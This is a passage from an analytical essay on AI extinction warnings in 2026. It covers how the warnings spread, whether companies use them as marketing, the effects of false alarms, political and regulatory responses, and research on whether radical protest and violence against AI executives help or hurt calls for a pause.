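Lichtenberg's explanation includes anger over data centers, which hardly existed when Hinton and Leike spoke. Three organizations that track public opinion found that it turned against data centers in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. By the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, were moving to pause or restrict construction. People who already disliked AI companies may have been readier to believe the worst about them. However, only the timing connects this anger to belief in the warnings, and someone who shares a post about extinction may not care about electricity bills.

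Coxon also had help spreading his warning. He gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview before he posted, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day with a similar warning. Lambert suspects that Coxon told AI safety groups about his plans and asked them to spread the post. Lambert considers this normal and doesn't think anyone foresaw the result. OpenAI happened to announce on the same day that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics.

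### Availability cascades

A warning can also spread because people are already repeating it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the finding that people judge an event to be more likely when examples come easily to mind. When people talk about a danger, it comes to mind more easily for others, some of whom then talk about it too. Some join in because they assume the others know something, and some because they would look callous or foolish if they didn't. Activists, companies and officials can set off such a cascade on purpose.

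People can copy each other rationally and still all end up wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed this in 1992 with a simple model in which people decide one after another whether to believe a claim. Each person sees what earlier people decided and has a private clue that is right 60% of the time. The first person follows her clue. The second follows his if it agrees with her choice and otherwise flips a coin. If the first two make the same choice, everyone after them should copy it, even when their own clue points the other way, so later decisions add no information about whether the claim is true.

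| After the first two people | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both chose correctly, and everyone follows | 48% |
| Both chose wrongly, and everyone follows | 28% |
| They disagreed, and the next two start again | 24% |

If we ignore the cases that start again, the crowd is wrong 28 times out of 76, or 37% of the time. A person relying on her own clue would be wrong 40% of the time, so a crowd of millions can be barely better informed than one person.

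Real crowds are less mechanical than the model, and people with their own information may not follow the others. But the model explains why 150 million views are almost no evidence that Coxon was right or wrong. Kuran and Sunstein include the panic over Alar, a chemical farmers sprayed on apples, among their examples of harmful errors. They also count campaigns against smoking and the struggle for black civil rights as cascades, and they think such campaigns often do good by getting people to discuss a neglected problem.

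We can't determine which explanation is right from one case, because nearly everything changed at once. By September 2026 there had been agent incidents, a backlash against data centers and a week of startling news from OpenAI. Coxon also had his colleagues' support and good publicity. There are only four resignations to compare and at least as many possible causes, so several combinations of causes fit equally well. We are also studying this post because it went viral, so any unusual feature of it looks like the reason it spread.

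Chance may have played a large part. In an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), about 14,000 people listened to unknown songs, and most could see how often others in their group had downloaded each one. The same songs became hits in some groups and failed in others, although the best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Researchers could test what makes a warning credible by showing people Coxon's post with and without Hubinger's reply or the story of the shares. But this would measure belief rather than spread, and explaining why a post gets 150 million views rather than 5 million would require studying many more cases.

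### Do companies warn us in order to sell?

Coxon insisted that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". Fortune (2026) reports that skeptics see AI companies' talk of danger as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Others suspect the companies want rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

Anthropic's planned public share offering has strengthened both suspicions. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) gives the timeline. In late May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. On June 1 it filed confidentially for a share offering. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, which warns about self-improving AI and shows investors how productive its engineers have become. On June 9 it released new models. According to Axios, many people in September took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate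 fear marketing, because it came weeks before an offering that could value the company at $2 trillion.

The timing alone proves little. Anthropic's founders have warned about AI since they started the company in 2021, so some warning was bound to come shortly before the offering. A company that sells shares in the US must also tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue if it hides them, so both an honest company and a cynical one would have reason to mention the danger.

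The companies' actions on regulation are more informative. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports his main example, OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require. But voluntary safeguards are not an adequate substitute for an independent check, and a company that expects its product to be this dangerous should have good reasons for opposing one.

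Other evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are a sales campaign. A company trying to sell powerful AI would be unlikely to want Hubinger to admit that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's warning also threatened the share offering it was supposedly meant to promote. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology and has long accused Anthropic of using fear to get favorable rules, responded by demanding that the government pause the offering until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

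Anthropic has also lost business over safeguards. It refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the company said this would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The dispute wasn't about extinction, so it is only indirect evidence that Anthropic is sincere about that risk.

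Sam Altman once dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", but in September he agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down. Incidents at OpenAI may have changed his mind, or he may have decided that the marketing was effective. We can't tell which from his words alone. His agreement would be more convincing if OpenAI stopped opposing audits.

Whether it is plausible that companies want to keep out small competitors depends on the law they ask for. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would be a poor way to protect the largest developers from start-ups, because it would put its heaviest requirements on those developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Asking for restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run, would be more suspicious, because those models compete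 with Anthropic's and OpenAI's products at a much lower price.

The suspicion is reasonable for a company's official statements. It is much less reasonable for Coxon, who owned shares in the company he accused and none in Anthropic. It doesn't apply to Hinton, because he had left the industry by the time he gave his estimate.

### False alarms

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages over nine months, and when it released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Many researchers had thought the precaution absurd, and the episode became a standard joke about AI companies' warnings.

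The warning about GPT-2 was only partly a false alarm. GPT-2 did little harm, but later models made fake text common and easy to produce, so OpenAI identified a real danger but expected it from the wrong model. Nobody lost much by waiting nine months for GPT-2, since its writing was only passable.

The open letter of March 2023 failed in a different way, because the AI companies ignored it. None of the leading ones announced the six-month pause it called for. Elon Musk, who signed it, had registered a new AI company that same month. The signatories hadn't predicted a catastrophe within six months, so the absence of one didn't prove them wrong. But people may have learned from the episode that someone can call for a halt and keep developing AI without consequences.

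Research on weather warnings suggests that false alarms do some harm. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes in the United States caused more deaths and injuries where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. But Dow and Cutter (1998) interviewed people in South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996 prompted evacuation orders there but hit North Carolina instead. They found that the false alarms had little influence on whether people expected to leave next time.

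In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), participants decided whether to treat roads against ice, using advice that varied in how often it gave false alarms. More false alarms made people trust the advice less and follow it less often, but the differences were modest. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than a small reduction in false alarms did.

This favors warnings that state a probability. If people correctly estimate a danger at 10%, nothing will happen nine times out of ten. Listeners would then have reason to feel deceived if they had been told "AI will kill us," but not if they had been told "10%." The comparison with weather is loose, though, because people find out within the hour whether a tornado arrives and can learn from many warnings, but they can't learn from repeated extinctions.

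Coxon's reach suggests that three years of unheeded warnings hadn't stopped people from listening to new ones, but it doesn't show that the earlier warnings did no harm. Without them, even more people might have believed him, or officials might have acted sooner.

### What politicians said

Within about two days of Coxon's post, Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation to pause AI development. Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators with Hinton, Ajeya Cotra and Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute.

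Sanders and Casar had announced their bill five days before Coxon resigned, and members of both parties had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. His warning seems mainly to have given legislators a reason to press harder for what they already wanted. A week later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were urging congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The next day, House members made a similar appeal (U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

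The warnings did not persuade the Trump administration, but its members gave different reasons. On September 13, Trump told reporters that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to The Times of Israel. He did not explain why they wouldn't happen. He also said "We could put guardrails", and that whoever wins in AI wins.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made an argument against pausing that applies even if the danger is real. "We can't pause," he said on the day Coxon resigned, "because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. His argument counts against a pause by the US alone, but his claim that China won't pause is a guess until the US offers a joint one. He also assumed that losing to China is the worst possible outcome, which people who fear extinction dispute.

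Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, warned against a "doom loop" and said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could reduce the harm. That may be true of ordinary harms, but competition between companies is the pressure Coxon was complaining about. Michael was also hardly a neutral judge of Anthropic, since he told reporters the same day that his department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company.

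In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Neither was speaking for the government.

The Fudan University analysis is the clearest sign of how some Chinese experts see American warnings, though it dates from June, before Coxon resigned, and isn't government policy. According to the analysis, Anthropic's June paper was largely a commercial move, and a pause probably couldn't be verified because companies can train models secretly in private data centers. If Chinese officials agree, frank statements by American researchers probably won't persuade them. They might take an American offer more seriously if it included inspections of American data centers.

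### What governments did

Governments had acted on warnings about AI before Coxon. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognized the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A few days earlier, President Biden had ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. California and New York passed safety laws for frontier developers later that year.

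The Trump administration changed its behavior in 2026 in response to a different danger, AI's ability to hack software. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a remarkable shift in the administration's statements to April, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Anthropic withheld the model from the public, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, and gave about 40 organizations access to test it and fix their software. In June, Trump issued an order on frontier AI that relies on voluntary cooperation. The Next Web reports that the White House used national security powers that same month to force two Anthropic models offline. In August, the government began voluntary security reviews of new models.

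Officials who dismissed talk of extinction took a warning about hacking seriously. Outsiders could check whether the model found real flaws, and the warning fitted officials' existing worries about national security. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic may also have made it more willing to act against the company's models.

Congress has moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills got through House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) blames a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation. Members have also disagreed about state laws. Bullock thought that summer's draft Great American AI Act had the best federal safety rules anyone had proposed, but would do more harm than good by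 overriding so many state laws.

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing AI development, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and only one Republican has backed it.

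| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws, 2025 | Require safety plans and incident reports from large developers | Enacted |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Sets up cooperation with AI companies | Issued, but cooperation is voluntary |
| Federal model reviews, August 2026 | Examine new models before release | Running, but voluntary |
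| FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports, with no binding federal safety standards | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability, possible speed limits | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause on advanced AI, permanent ban on superintelligence | Bill |
| Treaty on superintelligence | International limits | A suggestion by one former British minister |

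None of the measures in the table that are already in force stops or slows AI development, and all of them predate Coxon's resignation. City politicians listened to him too. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of the City Council invited him to testify on October 5, alongside AI company representatives, while the council considered its own safety bills. But a city can't do much about a race between companies that could train their models elsewhere.

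## Do radical protest and violence help or harm the case for a halt?

Most people who want to halt AI development write, lobby or march. A few have blocked office doors or gone on hunger strike. Prosecutors say that in April 2026 a 20-year-old who had written about "our impending extinction" tried to kill Sam Altman. How radical acts affect the rest of the movement depends partly on whether the public distinguishes between ordinary campaigning, radical protest and violence.

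The radical flank effect is the change that a movement's radicals cause in support for its moderates. Support can rise if people contrast the two groups, because the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and a politician may welcome someone who only wants audits. It can fall if people lump the groups together, because anger at the radicals then spreads to everyone who shares their cause.

The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea in 1984, when he found that white donors gave more to moderate Black organizations in the 1960s as more radical ones became prominent. But history alone can't show which caused which. Radicals may turn to drastic tactics because moderates are already winning public attention.

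### Radical tactics and radical demands

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested the effect, one on animal rights with 1,116 Americans and one on the climate with 1,656. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics. Radical demands included ending all fossil fuel use within a year, and radical tactics included damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

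| First group | Support for the moderate group: animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, moderate demand | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Peaceful, radical demand | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demand | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical demand | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderates by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. This is a small effect, half the average effect of a frightening health message. Radical demands did not reliably change support for the moderates.

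The radicals themselves lost support. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group was about one point lower on the seven-point scale when it used radical tactics, and almost two points lower when it made a radical demand. The demand didn't measurably help anyone else.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favored a positive result, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. In ordinary life, someone may hear about a radical group months before a moderate one and remember only that "those activists" throw stones. Opponents will also try to persuade the public that the groups are the same.

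Other experiments have had mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found that radicals increased support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people. In an American one with 455, the radicals' only effect was to reduce support for themselves. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 and 511 people, in which extreme protests turned people against the activists without reducing support for the wider climate movement. But *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier paper by Feinberg, Willer and a colleague, found harm to the cause itself. In its three experiments, people identified less with a movement after reading about its extreme tactics, which included inflammatory rhetoric.

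### Just Stop Oil

The best-known test outside the laboratory examined a protest in November 2022, when the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, a research organization that knew about the plan in advance, had the pollster YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the analysis in a journal in 2024.

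Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but this link was too weak to explain most of the increase. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support, so awareness would account for a rise of about 0.02 points out of the actual 0.06. The UN climate conference COP27, which took place at the same time, may account for some of the rest.

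Support for climate policy also rose, but the protests didn't seem to be the cause. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were, if anything, slightly less likely to have become more supportive. A campaign can therefore help a moderate organization without building support for the policies the protesters want.

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, studied the group's whole three-year campaign. Just Stop Oil got far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but newspapers mostly covered it as civil unrest and crime. They found no sign that the campaign had turned the public against Britain's climate targets, and it did make politicians talk about new oil and gas licenses. Its effect on support for climate activism was less clear. Courts sentenced five of the group's members to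 four or five years in prison.

### What this means for a movement that disagrees about its goal

Yudkowsky and MIRI make radical demands, but they pursue them with books and draft treaties. If Simpson and colleagues' results apply to AI, asking for a shutdown doesn't by itself make Amodei's pacing look more reasonable. It could still help in other ways, perhaps by making a previously unmentionable policy easier to discuss, but these experiments didn't measure that.

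Another weakness of the comparison with climate groups is that Amodei runs one of the companies the protesters want to stop, whereas Friends of the Earth isn't an oil company. People who sympathize with the protesters may see him as their opponent rather than as the reasonable wing of their movement. The experiments apply better to senators who want licensing, or to peaceful groups that ask for a pause.

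The largest protest network is PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023. Its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes PauseAI's history and lawful methods, such as demonstrations and meetings with members of Congress. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organization PauseAI US, says she expelled two members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, because they wanted to break the law. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Reichstadter went to jail in December 2025, accused of violating a court order to stay away from the company.

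In September 2025 Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and two other men did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if the other leading companies agreed to. Four months later Hassabis expressed support for a joint pause, which is close to what Trazzi wanted, but there is no evidence that the hunger strike influenced him.

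Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these protests changed public opinion or policy. *Go mobilize*, a 2023 essay, drew lessons from the protests against genetically modified crops and concluded that AI protesters would struggle because they lacked political allies. The protesters now have some, including Senator Sanders. But polls already found majority support for a pause in the first weeks after the 2023 open letter, before PauseAI existed, so the protests can't have created that majority.

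### Threats and attacks

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, which quotes WIRED's report, says police had received an emergency call about a man making threats near the company's offices. An internal message warned that someone from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". According to Goldman, callers told police that the man was Kirchner and that he had threatened to "murder people". He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. He was still missing in April 2026.

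Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, from Texas, of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home on April 10, 2026, setting fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Hadas Gold, in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's house charged with attempted murder*, reports that he hit the glass doors with a chair and said he wanted to "kill anyone inside". Nobody was hurt.

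Officers found kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning". Local News Matters reports that the document called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, and that it listed names and addresses. State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. Federal charges include possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that covers firebombs.

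He pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said at a hearing in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*). The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, so at that point no court had decided what he did or why. Police had been trying to identify a woman who phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*).

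PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. In one he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says none explicitly called for violence. He asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him it would. The rule kept violent talk off the forum but apparently didn't change his views.

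Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, that threats against AI companies increased in 2026. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone, and police did not arrest him.

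Fear of extinction doesn't explain all of these threats. Someone who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened its employees' children as punishment for a supposed theft. In November a South Korean man told Anthropic's chatbot that he would blow up the company's headquarters, apparently as a joke after its answers had frustrated him (AFP, 2026, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*). The number of threats is therefore a poor measure of how many people fear extinction enough to hurt someone.

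### Does talk of extinction incite violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thinks apocalyptic language can radicalize anxious young people even without an explicit call to act. She told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if constant predictions of doom from Yudkowsky and others push someone "to extreme action", though she accepts that Elmore never advocates violence.

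The argument behind this charge starts from most people's belief that you may use violence to stop a murder if nothing else will work. If AI companies are about to kill everyone, violence against them would seem to be justified too. Kirchner apparently reasoned this way. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that he considered almost anything he did justifiable because OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth".

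This reasoning leaves out whether violence would stop anything. If someone killed a chief executive, the company would appoint another, its models would still exist, and its competitors in the US and China would carry on. The attack would probably also damage the campaign for a halt. Omar Wasow's study of Black-led protests in the 1960s found that support for the Democrats rose in counties near nonviolent protests, while violent protests in 1968 shifted an estimated 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans. Those violent protests were riots, not assassination attempts, but they resemble an attack on Altman's home more than the stone-throwing in the flank experiments does.

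This reply depends on the facts, so it won't restrain someone who has convinced himself that his attack would work. In their work on the "unilateralist's curse", Nick Bostrom and two colleagues explain why such a person is likely to be wrong. If thousands of people can each act alone, the one who does will usually be whoever most overestimates the benefits. So even someone certain that AI will kill everyone has good reason to follow a strict rule against private violence.

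That rule doesn't apply in the same way to governments. People who want a binding halt want governments to use force, as a last resort, against those who break it. But companies can know in advance what a law forbids. They can obey it, challenge it in court or campaign to repeal it, and voters can remove the legislators who passed it. Moreno-Gama, if the charges are true, gave Altman none of these protections. International strikes on data centers also lack some of them.

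Under US law, extinction warnings fall far short of incitement. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish speech that advocates lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. "AI will kill us all" doesn't advocate a crime. But a speaker can contribute to violence without breaking the law, so we still need to know whether warnings make attacks more likely.

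Some evidence suggests that words can encourage violence. Nathan Kalmoe (2014) found that mildly violent political metaphors, such as talk of "fighting", increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) found that when hostility to refugees increased on Facebook in Germany, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where people used Facebook heavily. Local internet outages weakened this link, which suggests that the posts caused some of the attacks.

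These studies are about violent language and hostility toward a group of people. A post that calls named executives murderers is much closer to what Müller and Schwarz studied than a forecast about AI is. Speakers therefore have a practical reason to avoid threats and contempt, besides the reasons of fairness discussed earlier.

Individual cases can't settle whether warnings about AI lead to violence. Both Kirchner and Moreno-Gama spent time among people who fear extinction, but someone already inclined to violence may seek out such groups. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, warnings about AI may have determined whom he attacked more than whether he attacked anyone.

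There are also too few attacks for statistics to help. In April 2023, 9% of Americans, or more than 20 million adults, thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. Almost none of them have attacked anyone. But if the belief raised each person's chance of attempting murder by one in ten million, we would expect about two more attacks, and no survey could detect such a small change. Weiss-Blatt could therefore be right that warnings contribute to violence, even though practically everyone who believes them remains peaceful.

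If she is right, it still doesn't follow that people should stop warning about extinction. Newspapers report that a factory is poisoning a river, even though an angry reader might attack its owner. We should judge the report by whether it is accurate and avoids encouraging an attack. Critics of the warnings also tend to ignore what the companies say. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) think the industry adds to the danger by describing AI as disruptive and inevitable, because this can make people desperate.

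Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against treating people who want regulation or a pause as extremists. He points out that the Luddites, English textile workers who objected to how factory owners introduced machines, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI similarly thinks nonviolent organizing matters more after the attack, because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

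The companies' response could make this harder. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, September 2026) reported that the company was building a way to monitor its opponents. After the events of April, Anthropic has good reason to look for threats. But if it treats peaceful marchers as suspects, it will give them another grievance and may make them less willing to report someone who worries them.
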